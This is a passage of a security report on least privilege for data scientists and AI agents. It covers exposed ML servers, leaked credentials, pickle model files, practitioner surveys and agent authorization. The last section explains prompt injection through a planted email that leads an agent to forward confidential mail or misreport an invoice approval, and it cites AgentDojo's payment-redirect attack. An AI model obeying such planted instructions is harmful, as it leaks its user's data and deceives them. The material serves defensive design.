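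The Google case needed controls stricter than least privilege because Ding already had legitimate access to confidential files. Even when a company applies least privilege perfectly, an employee can take whatever the job requires them to access. The measures that might have helped, such as control of clipboard copying, belong to the third insight security level and are burdensome to impose on everyone. It is less clear whether the 2023 OpenAI breach needed stricter controls. Least privilege in principle covers chat channels too, but few companies apply it there because the channels exist for open discussion. To apply it, OpenAI would have had to treat its research conversations as a protected asset.

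Setting stricter rules by job title would have worked badly. Ding was a software engineer and the OpenAI employee was also an engineer, so special rules for data scientists might have missed both. Hacktron and Cathedral got in through a discussion forum and business software, and protecting only research staff and research machines would not have made those systems any safer. Rules based on the asset would have covered Google's confidential files, the conference room and the research channels, whoever used them. Companies would still have needed sound baseline controls on all their systems, because outsiders got in through ones that nobody would have listed as sensitive.

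The case for extra restrictions is stronger for AI systems. ChatGPT's connection to the code store gave an intruder with a stolen forum login access to source code, and OpenAI's internal AI tool allegedly helped an engineer learn about meetings the engineer had no work reason to know about. In both cases the organisation could have narrowed the system's access without reducing that of its staff. For example, an assistant that answers questions about product documentation does not need access to executives' travel plans.

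### The limits of six cases

These are only the incidents that became known. Security firms found three of them and had a commercial reason to publish. Prosecutors made the other two insider cases public, but a thief who quietly copies a file and stays in the job may never be prosecuted. None of the six involved a known theft of model weights, which may mean that companies protect weights well or that nobody has detected such a theft.

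The cases also give no base rate. Nobody has counted the research teams that shared files through misconfigured links without harm, or the laboratories that left code repositories open without an intrusion. Without these counts, a company cannot use the incidents to estimate the yearly probability of a breach, which the Gordon-Loeb model requires. Measurements of exposed credentials and permissions fill part of the gap, but not every exposure leads to a breach.

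The cases also do not compare research staff with other employees. Suppose a bank finds two leaks in a year among its 50 data scientists and 20 among its 5,000 other employees. The data scientists are ten times as likely to leak. But if each of them also handles ten times as many sensitive records, the rate per record is the same, and access to records explains the difference better than profession does. No company in these six cases has published the figures needed for this comparison.

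Missing controls look easy in hindsight. Before September 2026, nobody could say which of OpenAI's many rooms needed a camera, though the conference room seems an obvious choice now that a recorder has been found there. All four companies are also unusually attractive targets. A telephone company with a churn model will probably never find a recorder behind its television, but it could easily have an analyst who shares a customer extract through a link that gives access to the whole storage account, and a scanner alert that nobody reads.

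## Measurements of exposed tools, credentials and permissions

Researchers and security companies have tried to measure how common weaknesses are, which six incidents can't show. They scan the internet for machines that respond to anyone, search published code for passwords, and compare the permissions accounts hold with the ones they use.

### Notebook servers and machine learning tools

An intruder who gets into a notebook server can run code on it with the owner's permissions. Under its policies, the San Diego Supercomputer Center treats a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account", according to *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025).

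Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, looked up 15 AI tools in FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. On 20 April 2025, FOFA listed 24,531 servers running Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software. The researchers sent requests without a password to a sample of 379 servers, and 53 answered. The answers revealed the software's version, which helps an attacker choose a known flaw, but none of the requests for files, sessions or the processes that run code succeeded. Although the sample contained no fully open server, there could still be nearly 200 among the 24,531.

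The results were much worse for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Of 384 sampled servers, 309 answered without a password, and three-quarters listed their models. Ollama has no login, whereas Jupyter requires a password or token unless someone turns that off. A normal Ollama installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard container setup opens it to every network the machine is on.

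*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes this as a common pattern in AI software, where the makers assume that a trusted network surrounds the tool and leave the operator to provide one. MLflow, which data scientists use to record experiments and store models, also requires no login by default, according to Tenable's *MLflow Unauthenticated Access* (2024). An MLflow server often holds credentials for file storage, databases and the machines that train models, as the security company CrowdSec points out, so an intruder can reach those systems as well as the experiment records.

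A tool's default settings seem to matter more than the kind of person using it. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found 1,652 of about 5,200 Ollama servers open without a login, but only 24 of more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install alongside Ollama. A company can therefore fix much of the problem, with no extra work for its data scientists, by giving them a ready-made installation with the login switched on.

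The number of exposed servers is much less certain than the headlines suggest, as several counts of Ollama show.

| Source | How they counted | Date | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Entries in a search engine | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Xu and colleagues | Servers that answered a daily scan | 25 April 2025 | 16,821 |
| Xu and colleagues | Same scan, final day | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
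| LeakIX | Servers found without a login | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Marr | Machines with AI-related names | 2026 | About 5,200 |

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned every IPv4 address almost daily for a year. Their highest daily count of Ollama servers came five days after the search-engine count and was about a ninth of its size. Over the whole year they found Ollama servers at 152,137 different addresses, close to the search engine's total, so the search engine may well have kept entries for servers that were already gone. The security company LeakIX reported a count much closer to the daily scan's in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026).

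More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, while about a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. Operators rarely upgraded the servers that stayed online. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running an affected version and rechecked them in February 2026, between two months and a year later. At most 2.9 per cent had upgraded. The share of affected servers still fell for some of the flaws because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software, so a security team that tracked only that share could wrongly conclude that operators were upgrading.

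Jenkins, a tool for building and testing code, provides a rough comparison. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the scanning company Censys showing that 5 to 9 per cent of exposed Jenkins servers were upgraded each month. The gap between the Jenkins and Ollama rates may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies define an upgrade differently and an Ollama server that moved to a new address would count as gone. Still, the gap suggests that people set up AI servers as experiments and then forget them.

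The most recent count of AI software as a whole also comes from Censys, which found 267,915 exposed addresses in July 2026, 63 per cent more than nine months earlier. The number of exposed industrial control systems grew by only 4 per cent in two and a half years. AI software grew faster mostly because it is new, and the difference does not establish that its users are careless. Data scientists did not necessarily set up most of these servers. About 43 per cent run n8n, a general tool for automating office tasks that people now also use to connect AI agents to other services. Censys (2026) gave a total of over 294,000 in an earlier preview, so even one company's counts can differ by about a tenth.

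*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that three in four of the exposed n8n servers whose version Censys could read were running a version with a critical flaw. These servers store passwords for the services they connect. Censys, which sells tools for finding such servers, notes that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken in.

Servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) raise the same difficulty. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233, or about 41 per cent, required no login. When the researchers examined a random selection of these, they found one that exposed real sensitive information. Many of the others may be open on purpose, as a weather server might be. *Exposed by Design* (2026) flagged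 authentication problems on 380 of 414 servers, a far higher share, probably because it also counted logins that lacked recommended features. The number of servers it confirmed fell from 464 to 296 within three days in July 2026, so a single day's scan can be misleading.

Hammouchi and Lenzini came closer to measuring harm by setting up decoys that imitate AI services and record what visitors try. Three sources sent one of the decoys a program built to collect cloud credentials. The decoy never runs what it receives, so nobody lost anything, but the attempt shows that attackers look for these servers and want the credentials on them. The researchers do not know how many real servers received the same program, so they cannot say how common such attacks are.

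Few scans identify who owns the exposed servers. More than half of the Ollama addresses had no registered name that might hint at who ran them, so the results mix hobbyists with large companies. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* describes an exception, in which more than 2,000 servers had an Nvidia monitoring tool open without a login. Researchers at the security company Lava traced them to about 300 organisations. The tool reveals the hardware and how busy it is, and a flaw let strangers crash it. Outside scans also miss internal systems. If the telephone company had a notebook server that any employee could open without a password, none of these studies would have counted it.

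### Credentials in published code

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaks, reported 23.8 million leaked credentials in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25 per cent more than in 2023. It found that 4.61 per cent of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned contained at least one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites these figures only as evidence that many credentials are already exposed. It also cites academic research on GitHub, which found that many credentials still worked long after their owners had published them.

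*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) similarly counted exposed credentials in small applications built around AI models, which people publish on hosting sites such as Hugging Face. It found 3,418 different credentials in 4,846 applications, mostly in the source code. It also found that 936 applications wrote credentials into their logs while running. Hugging Face's own application for training models logged credentials, as did many applications derived from it. Correcting one widely used template can therefore prevent more leaks than warning every user.

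On Hugging Face, 3,209 applications had credentials in their source code. The paper's percentages imply that it covered roughly 940,000 applications there, so about one in 300 leaked credentials this way, compared with about one in 22 GitHub repositories in the other study. The comparison does not suggest that people who build AI applications are less careful, but it does not show that they are more careful either, because the two studies used different detectors and GitHub repositories tend to hold more code.

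There seems to be no separate count for public notebooks. They are probably harder to check than ordinary code, because a password can stay in a notebook's saved output after the author deletes the line that printed it.

Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that teach an AI agent a task. They leak credentials in ways that existing detectors do not cover, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Someone can write a password into the plain-language instructions, or a script can print one in output that the agent's model then reads. An organisation that already scans its code for credentials would also need to scan agents' skill instructions and script output, but it could keep its data scientists under the same scanning rules as its programmers.

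### Model files that can run code

Files in Python's pickle format are dangerous because their loading instructions can import a function by name and call it with given values. A malicious model file can call the function that runs operating system commands, so the command runs as the file loads, before the model is used for any predictions.

Safetensors, the main alternative, has no such instructions. Each file starts with the name, shape, number type and position of each of the model's arrays, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program only has to copy the numbers into memory.

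Safetensors, the safer format, has not displaced pickle. *PickleBall* (2025) followed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that pickle models were still prevalent and that their monthly downloads were rising. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) helps explain why. It examined 418 changes that added safetensors files to existing repositories, and 95.7 per cent came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Nearly all the converted repositories (98.7 per cent) kept the old files, so programs that request the old format still get it. The tool had to load each pickle file to convert it, and in 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to hijack the tool.

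Changing the file format does not end the risk either. A model's weights need code that defines how to combine them, and for unusual models that code may come from the same repository. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) explains that a setting called "trust remote code" makes a common model library download this code and run it with full rights on the user's machine. A company that accepts only safetensors files therefore also needs a rule about this setting, such as allowing it only for a fixed version of the code that a colleague has read. It makes more sense to tie both rules to loading models than to job titles, because any programmer who loads a model needs them.

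These studies count files that could run harmful code. PickleBall notes that Hugging Face hosts malicious pickle models, but a high share of pickle files doesn't mean a high share of malicious ones, and nobody has counted the companies that have loaded a malicious model.

### Unused permissions

Articles about least privilege often say that under 5 per cent of granted cloud permissions get used, a figure Rijo attributed to Microsoft in November 2026. Microsoft has published several similar figures, each with a different meaning.

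| Microsoft report | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 150 organisations | More than 90 per cent of identities used less than 5 per cent of their permissions |
| 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 1 per cent of permissions used; less than 5 per cent for non-human identities |
| 2024 | 209 million identities | 2 per cent of permissions used |

The 5 per cent figure first appears in Microsoft (2021), where it describes most identities, both human and non-human. In 2023 Microsoft applied it to programs only, while its *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gave 1 per cent for all identities. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023) gives the size of that report's sample. The newest figure is 2 per cent, from Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024), which uses 2023 data. Articles that need a current figure should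 use 2 per cent and state the age of the data.

The figures of less than 5 per cent for programs and 1 per cent overall don't show that programs use more of their access than people do, because "less than 5 per cent" could also mean less than 1. According to Microsoft, non-human identities outnumbered human ones by ten to one in 2023, and on average 80 per cent of them were inactive. Elsewhere, Microsoft puts them at 83 per cent of all cloud identities, or about five to one, with 40 per cent inactive for at least 90 days. The 80 per cent may be an average across organisations and the 40 per cent a share of all non-human identities pooled together, in which case a few large customers with low rates of inactivity could explain much of the difference.

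According to a Microsoft fact sheet (2023), more than 40 per cent of "super admins", accounts with access to all of an organisation's cloud resources, belong to programs rather than people. Someone who steals one of these programs' passwords can do whatever an administrator can. Microsoft also reports that super admins as a group use less than 2 per cent of their permissions.

The low percentages probably make the problem look worse than it is. Cloud companies offer tens of thousands of separate permissions, and a broad role can include hundreds that its holder doesn't know about. When the cloud company adds a service, the percentage in use falls, though the risk may barely change. A program with 1,000 permissions to start unused services can do less harm than one with a single permission to read every customer record. Microsoft classes about half of the permissions as high-risk, so the unused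 ones still matter, but a better measure would be the share of sensitive data that each account can read but never does. The samples also come from organisations that had a risk assessment or were customers for Microsoft's permission management product, and Microsoft had an interest in showing that they needed the product.

Figures about employees are weaker still. In an SC Media opinion piece, the head of a security company says that 96 per cent of employees do not fully use their access, but names no source. Even if accurate, the figure does not distinguish an employee with one unused folder from one who could open everything. The 2008 study of access at an investment bank at least concerns a real organisation, but it is 18 years old.

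### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare data science teams with other teams in the same organisation, or machine learning systems with its other systems. Such a comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether either group needs stricter controls. Marr writes that AI infrastructure was more exposed and more badly configured than any other software the company had investigated, but gives no figures for the other software. The Hugging Face and Jenkins comparisons are between different populations, and their results point in opposite directions.

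An organisation could make the comparison from its own cloud logs. The telephone company could list the tables each account may read and check which ones the account read in the past 90 days. It could then compare its data scientists with its other analysts, and the churn pipeline with its other scheduled programs. Unused access would be weaker evidence of unnecessary permissions for a data scientist who is still exploring than for the churn pipeline. The company could withdraw the pipeline's access to unused tables at once and restore access to any it turns out to need.

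## Surveys and interviews with practitioners

Researchers have used interviews and online surveys to ask people who build models about motives and expectations that logs don't record. The telephone company's cloud logs, for example, could show which tables its data scientists never open, but not why someone typed a password into a notebook or who that person expected to notice it.

Most of them asked about attacks on the model itself, a field called adversarial machine learning. It covers data poisoning as well as evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. For example, a fraudster might vary the size of a payment until the bank's fraud model lets it through. Two other attacks query the model, either to copy its behaviour (model stealing) or to find out whether a particular record was in its training data (membership inference).

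### Interviews and surveys up to 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations. All said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to defend models against attacks. Others expected their suppliers to deal with the problem. One respondent bought machine learning as a service and assumed the provider's algorithms would be robust.

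Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described a project, drew its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and marked possible threats. The researchers then described particular attacks and asked how they might apply. Five participants had not mentioned attacks on models before then. Four put the responsibility on someone else, such as a client or another team, and seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability.

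Participants also confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One thought membership inference required logging in to the company's computers, when an attacker only needs to be able to query the model. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason, such as improving accuracy. The confusion is bad for defending models but fairly reassuring for access control, because people who think of security in terms of logins at least take logins seriously.

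*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners by questionnaire, of whom 82 per cent claimed knowledge of machine learning and 34.5 per cent knowledge of security. Twenty-four people (17.3 per cent) said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems. The researchers found that only five of the descriptions were clearly about attacks on models, and in two of those the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Nine gave no useful detail, and the others included data breaches, a botnet and intruders who used the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

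One of the five cases directly concerns access. A partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Least privilege would not have stopped them, because they needed permission to write labels, but having a second person check a sample of the labels might have.

The researchers also asked practitioners about their most pressing security challenges before describing any particular attack. They counted 52 mentions of data problems such as leaks, 35 of ordinary security issues such as user access control, and 21 of attacks on models. The practitioners' concerns were therefore more closely related to access than the researchers' questions were.

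In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people, mostly data scientists and data engineers, to find out why defences were missing. They recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork with an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place.

Several practitioners had received no security training beyond a general company course on matters like passwords and phishing. Nobody had learned about attacks on models or security in data science from a course taken to meet a company's or client's requirements. Many had no contact with security staff. A data science manager in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and described the two groups as living in different worlds.

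When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, one participant said that nobody was. Others named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company. A few participants did more than they were asked, including one who removed private information from a dataset.

Some participants misjudged their exposure to attack. One engineer, whose company offered its models to customers through an online interface, believed that an attacker could craft misleading inputs only after breaking into the company's internal systems. In fact, anyone who can query such a model can try to craft these inputs.

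Others understood the danger but had no time or money to address it. An employee of a defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four experts and millions of dollars a year. Another participant said a bank would not accept a less accurate model, so the security staff would have to adapt.

### Who owns AI security

Newer surveys suggest that responsibility is still unsettled, though they cover AI in general and rarely single out the people who build models. In 2025, Acuvity AI asked organisations who owned AI security. According to Security Magazine, 29 per cent named the chief information officer, 17 per cent the chief data officer and 15 per cent the infrastructure teams. Only 14.5 per cent named the chief information security officer, who usually leads security. The report, which Proofpoint (2025) also publishes, attributes weak governance to this spread.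 The figures do not establish that, because each company may have one clear owner even if the role differs between companies. Acuvity AI and Proofpoint both sell security products.

Better evidence comes from people describing their own organisations. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of industry professionals, found that some departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially for keeping documents up to date, and thought another department should do it. Participants in cybersecurity and data analytics talked about weaknesses in the system, while those in marketing or business development tended to leave accountability to outside suppliers or compliance staff.

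*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports the results of a poll that the professional association ISACA conducted in its field. When asked who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm, 28 per cent of respondents pointed to the board or executives. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. The second finding is more worrying because a company can spend months deciding who is ultimately responsible, but it needs to know on the day of an incident who can switch the system off.

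*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sought consensus among 272 specialists, and the prevailing view was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One participant objected that this did not reflect reality, because it is difficult to hold even ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products. The consensus would not help the telephone company much. It develops its own churn model, so it is certainly responsible, but it still has to decide whether the data scientist, the engineer who runs the service or the security team is responsible within the company.

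*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) draws on authorised attempts to break into AI agents. It reports that, for security, developers often rely on vaguely worded instructions to the model or on end users who cannot fully assess the risks.

### Training and awareness

Only one of these surveys compares data scientists with other staff. In the Linux Foundation's *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey* (2024), half of the professionals called a lack of training a major challenge for writing secure software, compared with 73 per cent of those in data science roles. The Linux Foundation surveyed nearly 400 people, so the data science group was probably small. If it had 30 members, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way, and the gap would probably still be real. But the Linux Foundation asked only whether people found the lack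 of training a problem, so the gap could arise because data scientists know less to begin with or because they receive less training.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) covers 12 professionals, who filled in a ten-minute online survey, and 15 students. Professionals with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This contrast is fragile because one of the two measures of machine learning background narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, at 5.6 per cent, and with 12 people a single different answer could change the result. The researchers recruited partly at a 2023 conference, so the answers may date from then.

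Five of the 12 participants had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The answers did not support the hypothesis that company policies follow proper security practice for attacks on models. Two participants thought that companies could avoid attacks by following basic security hygiene, which is essentially the argument for equal controls. Others wanted companies to hire specialists or train their machine learning engineers.

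The students tried two exercises, including one in which they poisoned the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But most already specialised in information security, and the researchers did not test whether the students retained the lesson or worked differently because of it.

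Practitioners who know about a risk can also be falsely reassured by a security feature. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed 62 practitioners without telling them that the subject was security. Forty-four (83 per cent of those who answered) worried that loading a model could run hidden code. Only eight worried when a security-oriented mechanism was present, and half of those eight were mainly cybersecurity specialists. The mechanism may well reduce the danger without removing it, as when a safetensors model comes with its own code.

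### The missing question about access rules

No published survey seems to have asked data scientists whether they work under the same access rules as software engineers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a later survey by some of the same researchers, comes closest. It asked 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6 per cent of cases and no access to the model in 75.5 per cent. The survey's category for access within the company combined employees and clients, so the results do not separate data scientists from programmers or customers.

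The survey does show how an attacker could get around access restrictions. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) took a model from a third party and continued training it on their own data. About two in five of those who kept their training data closed had still drawn some of it from public sources. An attacker could tamper with the third-party model or the public data without having an account at the company.

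For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020), Serban, van der Blom and colleagues asked 313 practitioners about 29 recommended practices and ranked the practices by how widely teams had adopted them. Traditional software practices generally ranked below those specific to machine learning. Continuously measuring a model's quality came fourth, while automatic code checks came 24th and automated regression tests, which check whether a change has broken existing features, came 27th. None of the 29 practices concerned access control, so a team could have adopted all of them without restricting access at all.

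### Weaknesses in the samples and questions

The people who answered differ from the wider profession in ways that bias the results in both directions. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinationals, and both refused after internal risk assessments. Companies that assess the risk of an interview probably also have stricter controls than a start-up with ten employees, so the interviews may make practice look worse than it is. Mink and colleagues' freelancers may likewise see less of a client's security team than permanent staff do. On the other hand, some people Grosse and colleagues contacted for the 2022 survey looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant, which makes practitioners look better informed than they are.

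Nearly all the studies rely on self-reports. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks, so a person who reports no attack may have had no way to notice one. Managers can also be wrong about their own organisations. According to marketing material based on a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, half of leaders believed a formal AI security programme existed, while practitioners disagreed. SANS (2026) gives no matching figure for practitioners.

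The choice of questions matters most here. Someone who has never heard of membership inference may still encrypt their laptop and request only the data they need. One of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of no danger specific to models but insisted that the data must not leak. Ignorance of attacks on models is therefore weak evidence that data scientists handle access badly. Many accountants or web developers may well know little about attacks specific to their own systems too, but none of the interview studies included such a group for comparison.

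### What stricter rules would change

With those reservations, practitioners repeatedly give four reasons for weak security practice: unclear responsibility, little training, no visible attacks, and security measures designed for other work.

Stricter rules would partly settle who is responsible for security. Requiring a named person to approve access to the customer extract gives the extract an owner, but it doesn't determine who checks the churn model for poisoning or evasion. Machine learning teams have a poor record of assigning such tasks. Of the 29 practices that Serban and colleagues ranked in 2020, assigning an owner to each feature (an input variable that a model uses) was the least adopted.

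Access limits can contain the damage from poor training but do little to correct it. The engineer who thought that customers could not attack a public interface would have thought the same under any access rule. Role-tailored training, as in ETSI's standard, addresses the cause directly, and there are signs that requiring it works. Few of Mink and colleagues' participants had taken specialised security courses, and those who had often did so because a client or government agency required it. In the 2022 survey, people who knew about attacks on models also reported more safeguards, although they may equally have learned about the attacks through having the safeguards.

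The lack of visible attacks is harder to change. Organisations that had experienced a circumvention had more safeguards, which suggests that many act only after an incident. A strict access rule that works prevents incidents, which gives staff even less reason to believe in it. Logging and monitoring would help more because they record events that a security team can show to the people concerned, such as an attempt to download the whole customer table at night.

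Stricter versions of ill-fitting controls would probably make the last problem worse by adding delays and encouraging workarounds. There is also the least evidence for that problem, because participants complained about general courses, impractical research papers and lack of time, and the researchers did not ask whether access rules obstructed their work. Nor would a longer phishing course teach a data scientist about malicious model files. Several participants said they would use protection built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already had. The telephone company could provide a ready-made notebook installation that supplies database credentials automatically and blocks pickle files from outside, which would make its data scientists safer without requiring them to understand the threats.

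## Tests of access limits on AI agents

Safe defaults matter even more for AI agents than for data scientists. A company can teach data scientists about malicious files, but an agent works from whatever text it receives, some of which may come from an attacker. The company therefore has to limit what the agent can do if it follows the wrong instructions, and enforce those limits outside the model.

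### How an agent gets access and uses it

A manager who wants an agent to summarise incoming mail first connects the agent to the mail service, which lists the permissions the agent needs and asks the manager to approve them. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software presents instead of the manager's password. The usual standard for this is OAuth, in which each token carries "scopes", such as permission to read mail or to send it.

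The manager then asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software around the language model passes this request to the model with a list of available tools, such as ones that list and open messages. The model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its settings, such as the number of the message to open. The software runs the tool with the token, the mail service checks the token and returns the message, and the software adds the message to the model's input. The model then makes another tool call to open a message or writes the summary.

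A manager approves an AI agent's goal, but the model chooses the steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that this makes permissions hard to set in advance, because two routes to the same goal can use different data and services. For example, a mail agent might summarise messages on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, and permission to read a message does not include permission to pass it to another company.

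Prompt injection redirects an AI system through instructions hidden in content it reads. To attempt this against an agent that handles a manager's email, an attacker only has to send the manager a message. The model receives the manager's request and the attacker's message as one body of text and cannot reliably tell which to follow. If it follows an instruction to forward confidential messages, it produces an ordinary tool call, which the software runs with the manager's token. The mail service sends the messages because the token is valid and permits sending mail. It would refuse if the token allowed only reading.

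Many agents have access to far more than one mailbox. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes people giving agents their passwords, developers giving agents long-lived keys, and agents running under the laptop owner's local account. Williams (2026), in the announcement of a webcast for SANS, cites a survey in which 74 per cent of organisations ran agents that needed their own credentials, and 92 per cent did not replace those credentials at least every 90 days. Better methods are available on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where an agent can request temporary credentials that are narrower than its standing role and use a different set for each tool.

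### Equal access and stricter access

In September 2026 security specialists from AWS and SANS published guidance for companies that run or are building AI agents. Under its rule of equal access, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, an agent should not be able to open a record that its user cannot open through the normal application. The company applies the user's existing permissions when the agent searches for data, and filters the results before they reach the model. Merely instructing the model to withhold certain records does not work, because someone can prompt it to ignore the instruction.

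Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, argued at a conference in October 2026 that an AI agent should receive minimal rights of its own and not automatically inherit those of the employee who uses it. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," Rojas said, according to MeriTalk (2026). Rojas allowed for exceptions where an organisation has good risk management and has analysed its networks, but otherwise thought today's models were not mature enough.

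The two rules have the same effect when an attacker wants something the user cannot reach. If a planted email tells a manager's agent to fetch the finance director's files, both rules block it. The rules differ when the attacker wants something the user can reach. Suppose the manager can read salary reviews, send mail to anyone and delete messages. Under equal access the agent may do the same, so a planted instruction to forward the salary reviews would succeed. Under the stricter rule the agent may only read the inbox, so the forwarding fails. The choice therefore matters most for senior staff, administrators and data scientists with broad access to a data warehouse, and very little for a clerk who can open two folders.

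Besides equal access, the AWS and SANS guidance includes a warning against letting any single agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail agent has all three as soon as it can send mail. A company that followed the whole guidance would therefore also remove the sending permission, and end up close to Rojas's position. The approaches still differ in practice when somebody forgets a step, because an agent that starts with the manager's rights keeps any that nobody removes, whereas one that starts with none cannot send mail until someone grants it permission.

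Equal access would not have stopped the Hacktron intrusion at OpenAI either, because the employees whose logins the researchers used were allowed to read the code.

Neither rule prevents an attacker from falsifying the summary. A planted email could lead a read-only agent to tell the manager that the finance team has approved an invoice, and the manager might then pay it. Access limits prevent the agent from making the payment, but the manager still has to check the claim.

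### Default denial, task permissions and separate identities

Under default denial, the software checks every tool call against a list of permitted calls and refuses any the list does not cover. The AWS and SANS guidance calls this the most important design pattern for securing agents, because it still works when the model misbehaves.

Access checks need to cover the details of a tool call as well as the tool's name. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agents, includes one in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a check can tell them apart only by looking at the payment number and the recipient.

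In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can see, but by default none checked the values in each tool call against what the user had authorised.

Mellafe Zuvic then built a gate, ScopeGate, that reads its lists of permitted tools, accounts and amounts from a file that no model can change. The gate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get round it. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reasons for each refusal and tried again. It let through all ten legitimate calls, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still let through all ten about one time in 18. An early version accepted a payment amount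 that was not a valid number, so a gate needs testing like any other software.

A task-scoped permission ends with the task. For example, an agent that summarizes mail could be allowed to read messages that arrived since midnight, but only until it delivers the summary. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five parts: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the values in the call, the amount of data returned, and the rights an agent passes to a helper agent. A company could control the first four correctly for its mail agent and still expose salary reviews through a helper with wider access.

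A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) investigates. For example, an agent might be able to do a task with access to either the inbox or a shared archive. If neither contains the other, someone has to judge which is less sensitive. The paper's tasks were generated from published lists of permissions, so its results do not establish how often deployed agents face this problem.

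An AI agent with a separate identity has its own name and credentials, tied to the person it works for. If a manager's agent opens a file, the logs attribute the action to the agent, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the manager. NIST's least-privilege control covers AI agents, but it does not specify how to identify an agent or prove whom it acts for.

In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project that would use commercially available products to show how existing identity standards can distinguish agents from people, grant agents rights, link each agent to a user, log what it does and track where its data came from. NIST uses the paper mainly to seek advice, including on how to establish least privilege for an agent whose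 needs cannot be fully predicted, a problem that data scientists also pose. The project would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a NIST talk on 10 November. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online hub where it will release material and take feedback continuously. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, still describes the comments as input for a draft project description, so a practice guide is some way off.

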